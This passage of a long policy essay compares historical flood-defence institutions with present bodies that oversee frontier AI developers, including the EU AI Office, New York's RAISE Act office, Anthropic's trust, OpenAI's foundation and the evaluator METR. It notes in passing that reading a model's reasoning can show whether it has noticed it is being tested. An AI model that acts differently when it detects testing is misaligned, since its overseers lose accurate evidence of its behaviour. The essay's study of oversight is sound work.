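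The power to require corrective measures partly solves this problem. The Office could make a developer carry out the missing assessment, much as Dutch dike inspectors stayed until a repair was finished, but the model might already be in use by then.

Developers had to comply for a year before the European Commission could enforce the rules. They had to notify the Commission when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce the model's serious risks. The Commission reports that most of the relevant companies signed a code of practice, and that the Office received information and held technical "compliance dialogues" with them. This gave the Office a year to learn how developers work, but it also accustomed both sides to settling problems in private.

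No formal case against a provider of a general-purpose model appears to have become public in the first four months of enforcement. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and developers may be fixing problems quietly because the Office could now fine them. Outsiders can't easily distinguish either possibility from weak enforcement. The Commission has been willing to open a case about AI under another law. In January 2026 it began investigating X, the social media company, over sexually explicit images that people made with its Grok tool, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes.

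The EU has delayed other parts of the act through a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The rules for high-risk AI systems will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

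Staffing may limit the Office more than the law does. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Office also enforces transparency rules and bans on harmful practices for some AI systems, including those that developers build on their own models and those within very large online platforms. A scandal over a chatbot on a popular website could easily take inspectors away from slower work on dangerous capabilities.

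The Commission could rename or reorganise the Office by another decision, but it would still be legally required to enforce the act. To remove the powers, it would have to propose a new law and get the European Parliament and the member states' governments to approve it. This process makes it hard to change the law in secret, but it can still move quickly. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and it became law in time to stop the high-risk rules from applying in August 2026.

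### New York sends developers the bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act creates an office with the power to make rules within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Davis Polk, another law firm, noted that the office did not yet have a name.

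The office will depend mainly on what developers tell it. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article on the law, explains that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that members of the public will also be able to report incidents. This is a sensible precaution because the public can notice possible problems, as residents of New Orleans did when they noticed a possible leak before Katrina.

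Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks, report the results of their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The law firms do not mention any right for the office to test models itself. Without that right, the office could miss a faulty safety procedure, much as the inspectors in New Orleans missed the weak canal walls.

New York's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the RAISE Act. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the penalties as $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones, and $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of a year's revenue. Not filing for a whole year would cost $365,000. The penalties alone give a large company little reason to comply, though it may do so to avoid bad publicity or a lawsuit.

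New York's most unusual choice is to make large developers fund the office's operations, through what the encyclopedia article calls "pro rata assessments". The charges should start no earlier than 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. "Pro rata" means that each developer pays in proportion to some measure, which could be revenue, computing power or the number of models, for example, but the phrase does not specify which.

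An invented case shows how much this could matter. Suppose the office costs $8 million a year and three developers share the bill.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Models covered | Bill by revenue | Bill by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 billion | 2 | $4.8 million | $2 million |
| B | $15 billion | 2 | $2.4 million | $2 million |
| C | $5 billion | 4 | $0.8 million | $4 million |

The smallest company pays five times as much under one formula as under the other. A charge per model would also reward developers for releasing fewer models or persuading the office that a new model was only an update. Revenue is harder to manipulate but has little to do with how dangerous a company's models are.

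None of these bills would be hard to pay, since even $4 million is 0.08% of the smallest company's revenue. New York's developers could still object that the charge is divided unfairly, as Drypool's owners did. If one of four equal payers stopped owing the charge, the other three would each pay a third more.

The charge gives politicians less reason to cut the budget than CAISI's yearly appropriation does. Cutting $5 million from CAISI frees $5 million for legislators to spend on something else, whereas any saving from cutting the new office's budget in New York goes to AI developers. New York's legislature could still set a low limit on the office's spending, because the state constitution requires it to appropriate public money, including money from charges, before an agency can spend it.

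The developers who pay for New York's office have a reason to ask for a budget cut, as the largest landowners did in Flanders. They will not vote on the budget, but they can lobby the legislators who will. The law is already weaker than the original act, which Governor Hochul approved in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments cut the main penalties by 90%. Much of the rest brought the act closer to California's law, which makes compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states.

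Congress could also override the act. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise three years of funding for CAISI and pre-empt state laws, so it could strengthen the federal body while weakening or ending the one in New York. New York's own law allows a milder change, since the office can accept federal rules or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. This would spare developers from reporting twice, but New York would then depend on federal officials to keep their standard strict.

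### A task force and a new Congress

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026). A force led by an intelligence chief may be able to use secret information and get the president's attention more easily than CAISI can. But a president who creates a task force by announcement can dissolve it the same way, and intelligence agencies publish little of their work.

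The force could also weaken CAISI. If developers began showing their models to the force first, CAISI could lose its most important work even while keeping its name, staff and $10 million.

The bills to put CAISI into law will lapse unless Congress passes them before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. The new majority might want a center with legal powers, while the president might accept only one that works by agreement with companies.

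Congress has powers that CAISI lacks. Its committees don't need the president's approval to compel developers to hand over documents and answer questions. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts hearings and subpoenas on AI. Committees will need technical staff to know what to ask for.

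## Company trusts and outside evaluators of AI

Congress can order a developer to answer questions, but most of the people who examine frontier developers closely cannot. They work for bodies that a developer set up or lets in by agreement. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. METR, a research nonprofit in California, tests both companies' models with their permission.

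### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must weigh stockholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argues that this status is not enough, because it lets directors consider the public without making them answerable to it. The company therefore gave a trust the power to choose most of the board.

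The trust has five seats, and Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust owns a single share that earns no money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, writes that the majority is four of seven directors and that the trust needs an additional approval for one of the four. Without that approval, the trust could freely choose only three, which is a minority.

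Trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote for one-year terms, renewable without limit. The trust's lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that trustees had to consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. Zinner describes a duty to notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

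The trustees choose their own successors, as the medieval heemraden (water board members) of Rijnland did. This keeps investors from packing the trust with their own candidates, but it also means that nobody outside the company can replace trustees who have stopped asking hard questions.

In October 2026 the trust had four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Stubbs told Fortune he uses AI tools in his research every day, but none of the four became known for work in AI. Unless they get independent technical advice, they may have to rely on the company's experts, as the Orleans Levee Board relied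 on the Corps.

The fifth seat had been empty since August, when the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might one day want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even without owning any of its stock. There is no sign that Cuéllar did anything improper as a trustee.

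### What the trustees can't decide

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They don't approve new models, but they influence the company by advising it and choosing the directors who supervise its executives.

Reporters and close readers of the company's charter disagree somewhat about whether the trust can also block decisions. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says it can block important ones, under rules Anthropic had not disclosed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives a narrower reading, in which Anthropic has to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently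 capable model, and the trustees can then try to stop them through their directors. The warning may be short. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which examines an older charter, found that the trust would get five calendar days' notice before a sale of half the voting power.

### A majority with an empty seat

In February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four directors. On 14 April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May. The trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, when loops described the board.

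That left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, and he was one of the stockholders' three. So the trust's directors held an actual majority for less than seven weeks, then could not outvote the others for more than four months. There is no evidence that the board split along these lines on any decision. But the trustees lost their majority by leaving a seat empty, without any investor taking it from them. English councils likewise weaken their own position on drainage boards by appointing members who don't turn up.

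Anthropic's seven co-founders control the election of every director the trust doesn't pick. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company they own holds one special share with 50.1% of the vote on these elections and on almost everything else stockholders decide. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, it follows the public's votes. The share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

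The trust's own share does not expire, so the trustees should become more powerful as the founders leave. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes replacing the stockholders' directors slower.

Suppliers can influence the board without votes. After the November share sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, in shares that carry no ordinary vote. Google and several other companies that bought non-voting shares that month also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights isn't evidence that any supplier has used them to press the company. But the largest landowners in late medieval Flanders kept dike spending low even though they, too, held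 few board seats.

Anthropic has committed to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. It would still owe that money if its directors held back a profitable model because it was dangerous. The roughly $117 billion it raised in November would cover more than a year of such payments, so for now the directors have some room to be cautious.

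### Who can overrule the trust?

One early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, points out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. The company therefore had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The charter gives the trust more protection than this suggests. Under the version that loops describes, from September 2026, nobody can convert the trust's share into an ordinary one unless the trust consents. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must therefore be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public at the time. In 2023, the trust's lawyers had described three ways to amend the arrangement, but without the agreement, outsiders could not check how large a vote each required.

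The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter worry more about a trust that is too strong. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes their paper on the only three cases they know of in which a for-profit company gave guardians of its mission the power to override investors. The oldest case is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could defend the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the Israeli company that sold the ice cream there. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

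Fried thinks Anthropic's design is better because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Fried expects trustees who know this to push the company in their direction, but not so far that investors end the trust. The early critics saw the same power as the trust's main weakness. The two sides agree on how the power works but disagree on whether the trustees or the investors are more likely to be wrong when it matters.

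The November share sale may have changed who holds this power. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees have their own class of shares for voting on limited matters. If he and Fried are both right, the power has moved from outside investors to people inside the company. Insiders may care more about the mission than a pension fund does, but they are also the people the trust exists to check, and many of them own stock.

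The power to dismiss trustees could affect their decisions long before anyone used it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the trustees value stopping a dangerous release at 100 and keeping their influence over later decisions at 60. If they act, there is a probability *p* that others overrule them, release the model anyway and abolish the trust. Acting makes sense if 100 × (1 − *p*) exceeds 60 × *p*, or when *p* is below 0.625. If the trustees value their later influence at 300, *p* has to be below 0.25.

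Trustees who expect AI to become more important every year would therefore hold back more often, always saving their influence for a more serious case. The example leaves out the alarm that abolishing the trust could cause among staff, customers and regulators. That risk makes *p* smaller, especially if the trustees can explain their reasons in public.

### OpenAI's foundation

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board then reinstated Altman, and the safety-focused directors left. Fried counts this as a second case of guardians defeating their own purpose.

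The board had real legal power, but that power was of little use without employees willing to stay. The board might have won if it had explained itself better to the staff, so the episode is weak evidence that such boards must always fail. It does show that employees can decide the outcome even without a formal vote.

In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation too. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated over the change. Fried notes that the foundation still has a mandate from state attorneys general to focus on safety. He thinks this mandate matters more than the fact that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

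| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | Four of seven | All |
| Overlap with the company's board | A separate body | Nearly every foundation director sits on both |
| Power over safety decisions | Through the directors it chooses | A committee can veto them |
| Outside check on changes | None in the charter | Agreement with state attorneys general |

On paper, OpenAI's foundation is the stronger of the two. But nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they supervise decisions they have already made there. Gioino also reports that Altman selected the company's board. The committee is somewhat more separate. Its chair in 2025, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, had a seat on the foundation's board but could only observe the company's.

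The committee has no publicly known vetoes. OpenAI may settle the committee's objections before they reach a formal vote, or the committee may seldom object, and the public record doesn't show which.

Fried expects no conflict from the present directors but thinks people should judge such arrangements over decades, by imagining less agreeable successors. He also suspects that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares to the public at a good price, the company would ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement. They would then be in the position of the bishop and the commissions who arbitrated at Bunschoten. The attorneys general have no stake in the company's profits, and its managers can't dismiss them.

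### METR's money and access

METR measures what AI models can do on their own, particularly on long software and research tasks. It began as a team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. Donors pay for most of its work. The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, gave it about $17 million in 2024. As of 2025, METR had not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, although it had accepted computing credits and free access to models.

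Because METR is funded by donations, it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs developers to give it access to their models. A developer that dislikes a report can't cut METR's pay, but it can give METR less time with its next model, or none. The government institutes in Britain and the United States also depend on voluntary testing agreements, though legislatures could make access mandatory for them.

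METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, an OpenAI model, shows what terms an evaluator may have to accept. OpenAI gave METR access to the model before release, let METR read its reasoning and answered questions about its development. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said its other published reports had not needed such approval.

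It was probably a good bargain in that case. The model's reasoning can reveal, for example, whether it has noticed that it is being tested, which METR could not learn from the answers alone. But a right of approval can distort the public record even if every published sentence is true. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 models and finds serious faults in four, and developers refuse to approve two of those four reports. The public sees 18 reports, two of them unfavourable, and concludes that 11% of models have serious faults. The true figure is 20%. Readers could correct for this only if they knew that the evaluator had tested 20 models.

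Some developers may let evaluators work inside their companies. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting this part of a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier" while insisting that the rest apply to the whole industry. An embedded evaluator could see unreleased models and ordinary working practices that a visitor would miss. Dutch dike inspectors also lodged with the people they inspected, but landholders could not make them leave.

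### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said there had been a "breach of trust" by the three, and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

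The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other. Someone whose job is to inform an evaluator can still break a confidentiality rule in doing so, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively against people it finds inconvenient. To judge the dispute, outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI treated similar cases. OpenAI did have reasons to guard sensitive information, since a leak could help competitors or attackers.

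Whoever is right, the dismissals probably made METR's work harder. An evaluator learns some things from the access a developer formally grants, and others from employees who mention that a test was rushed or a result looked odd. Employees who don't know how much they may say tend to say less. This matters because outsiders often discover trouble through insiders, as auditors did at the Caldicot and Wentlooge drainage board in Wales. An agreement between a developer and an evaluator could state which employees may talk to the evaluator and about what.

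### How companies influence their regulators

A developer can weaken oversight without dismissing anyone or controlling a board. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture American regulation. Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials consider at all, came up in 15 interviews. Experts also mentioned advocacy such as lobbying (13), influence over academic research (10), companies' control of information (9), the industry's prestige among officials (7) and influence over the media (7). They worried that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily.

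Several of these channels also apply to private overseers. An evaluator that needs free computing credits is in a similar position to a university department that needs them. A developer that approves a report has the most direct control over information. Prestige may influence trustees, who meet founders they admire and see less of the people a bad decision would harm.

Seventeen interviews can identify how influence might work, but they can't measure how often it changes a decision. By counting seats, Corporate Europe Observatory (2025), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* that more than half the members of the committee writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act came from companies or consultancies. These standards matter because high-risk systems that follow them are presumed to meet the law's corresponding requirements. But as with the farmers on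 Dutch water boards, the count shows who could have captured the committee, not whether anyone did. Companies also employ many of the people who know enough to write a workable standard.

Stronger evidence would come from comparing a rule before and after companies lobbied on it, and ruling out other reasons for the change. The weakening of New York's RAISE Act shows how difficult it is to rule out other reasons. Developers had good reason to want the lower penalties, but a legislator with no sympathy for the industry might still have supported the changes that aligned the act with California's law.

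## What the cases share and where they differ

A water board can survive for centuries while its dikes decay, as some Flemish boards did. The things that help an institution survive may therefore do little to help it do its work. The table compares the water institutions and the AI bodies on both survival and how well they do their work. For the AI bodies, inspecting means examining models or developers.

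| Body | Dates | Who pays | Who inspects | Who sits on the board or runs it | Who supervises | Failure or reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish water boards | From the 1230s | Landowners | The boards' dike aldermen | Local landowners, under pressure from absentees | The count, who seldom stepped in | Large owners kept spending low |
| Boards of Holland and Zeeland before 1800 | From the 13th century | Landholders, in labour and later in tax | Dike reeve and heemraden | Landholders, increasingly the larger ones | Rulers and provinces, often as arbitrators | Inland owners were slow to share costs |
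| English commissions of sewers | 13th century to 1930 | Landholders who benefited | Local juries | Gentry whom the Crown appointed | Privy Council and royal courts | Drypool flooded during a dispute over costs |
| English drainage boards | From 1930 | Farmers and councils | The boards | Elected landowners and council appointees | No department oversees their governance | Auditors found weak checks |
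| Dutch boards since 1953 | Medieval origins | Residents, businesses and landowners, with State help | The boards, against legal standards | Elected residents, plus reserved seats | Provinces and the State | Mergers sped up after the 1953 flood |
| Orleans Levee Board | 1890 to the 2006 reform | Property tax and its own businesses | Board, Corps and state, once a year | Governor's appointees | Louisiana and the Corps, with unclear duties | Businesses took its attention |
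| Venice's first magistracy | 1501–1797 | Inheritance tax | Its own officials | Nobles on fixed terms | Senate, Council of Ten and inquisitors | Ended with the Republic |
| Venice's modern magistrate | 1907–2014 | National budget | State engineers who relied on the builder | State officials | Government in Rome | Closed after a bribery scandal |
| UK AISI | From 2023 | National budget | Its testers, if developers agree | Directors who answer to ministers | Cabinet Office | New name in 2025, new department in 2026 |
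| US CAISI | From 2025, replacing an earlier institute | Yearly appropriation | Its testers, if developers agree | Government officials | Commerce secretary | New mandate in 2025 |
| EU AI Office | From 2024 | EU budget | Its staff, with a legal right of access | Commission officials | European Commission | May have too few staff |
| New York's office | Due in 2027 | Large developers | Developers report on themselves | State officials | State financial regulator | Lower penalties before it opened |
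| Anthropic's trust | From 2023 | Its share earns no income | Apparently the company's own staff | Trustees who choose their successors | Insiders or investors may overrule it | Lost its majority through an empty seat |
| OpenAI's foundation | Present form from 2025 | Mainly its stake in OpenAI | Its safety committee | Mostly the company's directors | Two state attorneys general | The 2023 board had to reinstate the chief executive |
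| METR | From 2023 | Mostly donors | Its testers, if developers agree | Its own directors | No regulator of its testing | One report needed OpenAI's approval |

In most of the water cases, people who owned land behind the dikes paid for them and helped run them. None of the AI bodies reserves seats for the people a failure would harm. The AI bodies are also too young to show what makes such a body last, so any explanation can be tested only against the water cases.

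### Four explanations of endurance

Four things might explain why some boards kept their works in repair: an earmarked levy, inspection with penalties, a board drawn from those at risk, and a higher authority able to step in. If each is either present or absent, there are 16 combinations, and the eight water cases can cover at most half. That is too few to tell how much each factor contributes, but a single board that had one of the factors and still let its works decay can show that the factor is not enough on its own.

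A regular levy was not enough in Flanders. Its water boards had a land tax by about 1280, but the largest payers later kept it low. In Guelders, the money went to the wrong works. Van Bavel and colleagues describe a special tax on tenants there, which began around 1520 and paid for drainage mills. The rate doubled in 1532 and reached three times its original level in 1559. Meanwhile, landowners neglected the dikes, and serious floods returned.

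Some communities managed without a levy. Until the 1630s, farmers in northern Groningen maintained their own stretches of dike. A flood in 1570 killed hundreds of people elsewhere around the North Sea, but there is little evidence of many deaths in northern Groningen. In 1634 another flood killed many people further along the coast, but the few surviving burial records from northern Groningen show no rise in deaths.

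Inspection with penalties failed at Drypool, where the commissioners knew about the damage but could not make the landowners pay in time. It also failed in Groningen, after townspeople had bought much of the land. In 1687, the year after the first of the province's two great floods, a report noted that the dikes were in a precarious state. The city and the provincial administration each cited old customs to avoid paying, and each waited for the other to commit. Even after the second flood, which came 30 years after the report, a provincial committee insisted that the farmers assigned to each stretch were responsible for repairing it, though many could not afford to.

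Before 1953, landowners at risk of flooding elected most of the members of Zeeland's boards. The boards therefore had a reason to want good dikes, but they had too little land to tax, and the dikes were too weak.

The Camargue, in the Rhône delta, is the opposite case. In 1543 its landowners formed a water management body that Morera describes as one of the oldest of its kind still active. The clergy, nobles and wealthy townspeople of nearby Arles dominated it, and tenant farmers had no say. Members paid according to the amount and quality of their land. The banks of the Rhône flooded catastrophically only twice in the eighteenth century, and the owners recovered quickly both times by raising contributions and bringing in new investors. A board could evidently maintain the land even though it excluded most of the people who worked there.

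The Orleans Levee Board is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a higher authority can be relied on to correct a local board. The Army Corps had the power and the engineers to do so, but it had itself designed the walls that broke. In Flanders, Burgundian and Habsburg rulers failed to bring water management under central control, which Soens, in *Dijkenbouwers of rustverstoorders*, attributes more to their indifference than to local resistance.

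A strong state can also help the wrong side. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people can starve even when food is available, if they lose the means to claim it. Soens applies this idea to floods, arguing that mainly non-peasant groups, backed by an expanding state, violated coastal peasants' claim to protection. But a distant authority can be useful even when people avoid it. In eighteenth-century France, royal courts were so slow and expensive that landowners had a strong reason to settle disputes themselves. In the 1770s, one drainage association in western France recorded all its decisions as unanimous.

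Another possible explanation is that dikes stayed in repair when someone who would lose by a breach could make others help pay to prevent it. Venice's merchants could do this, but Flemish tenants and Drypool's landowners could not. Zeeland's exposed polders often couldn't make their inland neighbours contribute, and the people of New Orleans had little influence over the Corps' designs. Because it is easy to fit an explanation to known cases, this one would need testing on water boards elsewhere.

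### Ostrom's principles and the canals of Valencia

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for a set of conditions rather than a single cause. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied common-pool resources, such as pastures and irrigation water. It is hard to keep people from using such a resource, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for others. Many economists expected users to ruin these resources unless a government or a private owner took control. Ostrom found communities that had managed them for centuries, and identified eight design principles that they tended to share:

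1. Everyone knows what the shared resource is and who may use it.
2. Rules on use suit local conditions and take account of what users contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments respect the users' right to organise.
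8. Large systems have several layers, with smaller groups inside larger ones.

Unlike a pasture, a dike can protect one farm without leaving less protection for the next. But people can free ride on its upkeep, which Ostrom calls a provision problem. Irrigation canals have the same problem.

Around Valencia, in eastern Spain, the farmers on each of seven main canals elect a chief officer, called a syndic, who must own and farm land on that canal. For centuries the syndics have met as a water court on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The court uses no lawyers and decides cases immediately, and a syndic does not judge disputes from their own canal.

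When water is low, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. Farmers can take as much as their crops need, but anyone who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. Farmers therefore stay near the canal as their turn approaches, where they can watch the neighbour ahead of them and the guards with little extra effort. They also have a reason to watch, because stopping a theft may get them water sooner.

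Surviving records from Castellón, a similar district, list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 200 in each year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that roughly 1,000 irrigators each had 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 chances in total. The recorded rate of theft was therefore 0.8%. Even if the guards missed nine thefts out of ten, the actual rate would have been only 8%.

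The usual fine was a few pennies, although stolen water could save a season's crop in a drought, so the fine alone can't explain why so few farmers stole. Ostrom thinks monitoring and commitment support each other, because people follow a rule more readily when they can see that others do. Low fines let guards punish a desperate neighbour without making an enemy. Monitoring by neighbours would work less well for dikes, since an open water gate is easier to see than a weakness inside a bank.

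### Inequality and the state

In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) compares Ostrom's account with research done since the 1980s on the region's canals, disputes the idea that peasants ran them democratically under very stable institutions, and argues that Ostrom played down violent conflict. Control of the Júcar canal, south of Valencia, changed repeatedly. The Crown built the canal in the thirteenth century and ran it through royal commissioners from 1276 to 1350, when the town of Alzira took over. New rules in 1620 strengthened royal intervention and took power away from the town's oligarchy. From 1767, judges sent by the king had sole control until a drastic reform in 1845.

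The Júcar canal isn't one of the seven canals whose syndics form the Valencia court, so its history doesn't refute Ostrom's description of them. Ostrom also claimed only that lasting institutions change their rules through their own procedures, not that they keep the same rules. Peris-Albentosa accepts the central claim that local self-government worked, and argues that conflict often helped it by forcing users to negotiate better rules.

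Morera objects more broadly that Ostrom's theory drew on places where the state had failed, so it can't apply unchanged to Europe, where legal culture was strong. The objection is only partly fair, because Swiss and Spanish communities are among Ostrom's main examples. But the eight principles mostly require the state not to interfere, whereas at Bunschoten it took an outside arbitrator to make more landholders pay.

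Inequality is the more serious difficulty. Around 1300 the Flemish boards, with their assemblies, inspectors and judges, seemed to meet most of the eight principles. Then absentee owners acquired more of the land, and the same rules gave them control. Van Bavel and colleagues add that each sixteenth-century flood transferred more land from local owners to absentee investors, strengthening the group that had kept spending low. In all three regions the researchers studied, reform usually came only when floods directly hurt people with wealth and power.

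Flanders broke Ostrom's third principle, since tenants had no vote. But the principles don't explain how a community can keep rule-making open once a few members own most of the land.

AI raises a similar question about who counts as a user. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the eight principles to shared AI resources, including the benchmarks used to test models. Copying a benchmark doesn't use it up, but someone has to maintain it. The principles suit groups that share such work better than they suit the oversight of developers. If the developers are the users, the fourth principle would let them monitor themselves, which would put the public in the position of the Flemish tenants.

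### The boards that left no records

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions from survivors alone. Suppose 90 of 100 medieval boards had a levy and 10 did not, and one in five of each kind survived. Of the 20 survivors, 18 would have had a levy. A historian who studied only those 20 might credit the levy for their survival, although it made no difference.

Ostrom deliberately chose old institutions for the main chapter on success. The youngest was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. A later chapter examines failures, which partly guards against survivorship bias. But a community that failed in the fourteenth century is less likely to appear in either chapter, because a board that vanished stopped keeping accounts and its land may now be under water.

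The same problem affects counts of floods. The figures that van Bavel and colleagues give for coastal Flanders work out at about 7 recorded floods per century for 1250–1350, 19 for 1350–1425 and 24 for 1425–1570. But the last period had few permanent losses of land apart from those of 1488. Some of the apparent increase must come from better record-keeping, since the records are clearly thinner before 1400. The researchers therefore also looked at lost land, which is harder to overlook than a small breach, and at deaths, though early deaths are poorly recorded.

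Some people are missing from the records of boards that survived. Small landholders around Arles do not appear in the Camargue archives until the 1770s, when the large owners wanted them to help pay for the works. Such an archive may make a board look more harmonious than it was, because it omits the people with the most reason to complain.

### How often governments close agencies

Modern government records make it easier to count the bodies that disappeared. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman listed 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them, about 85%, still existed fifty years later. But this method leaves out every organisation created and closed between those dates.

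David Lewis avoided that gap in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He found that 62% had closed and that changes in political control were a major cause. The two results are compatible if agencies that have lasted for years are less likely to close than new ones. AI institutes founded since 2023 are more like the agencies Lewis followed than the established ones on Kaufman's list.

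In *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016), James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and missing performance targets did not make closure more likely. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be closed. This modestly supports giving an oversight body its own income, though the UK and US institutes have none.

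Closure is a poor measure of failure. If mergers count as closures, over 99% of the Dutch water boards of 1953 have closed. Yet the land they protected still has water boards, and most of it probably has stronger dikes now. The Orleans Levee Board stayed open throughout the years when it neglected its work, so this measure would not have counted it as a failure.

### How protection can add to the danger

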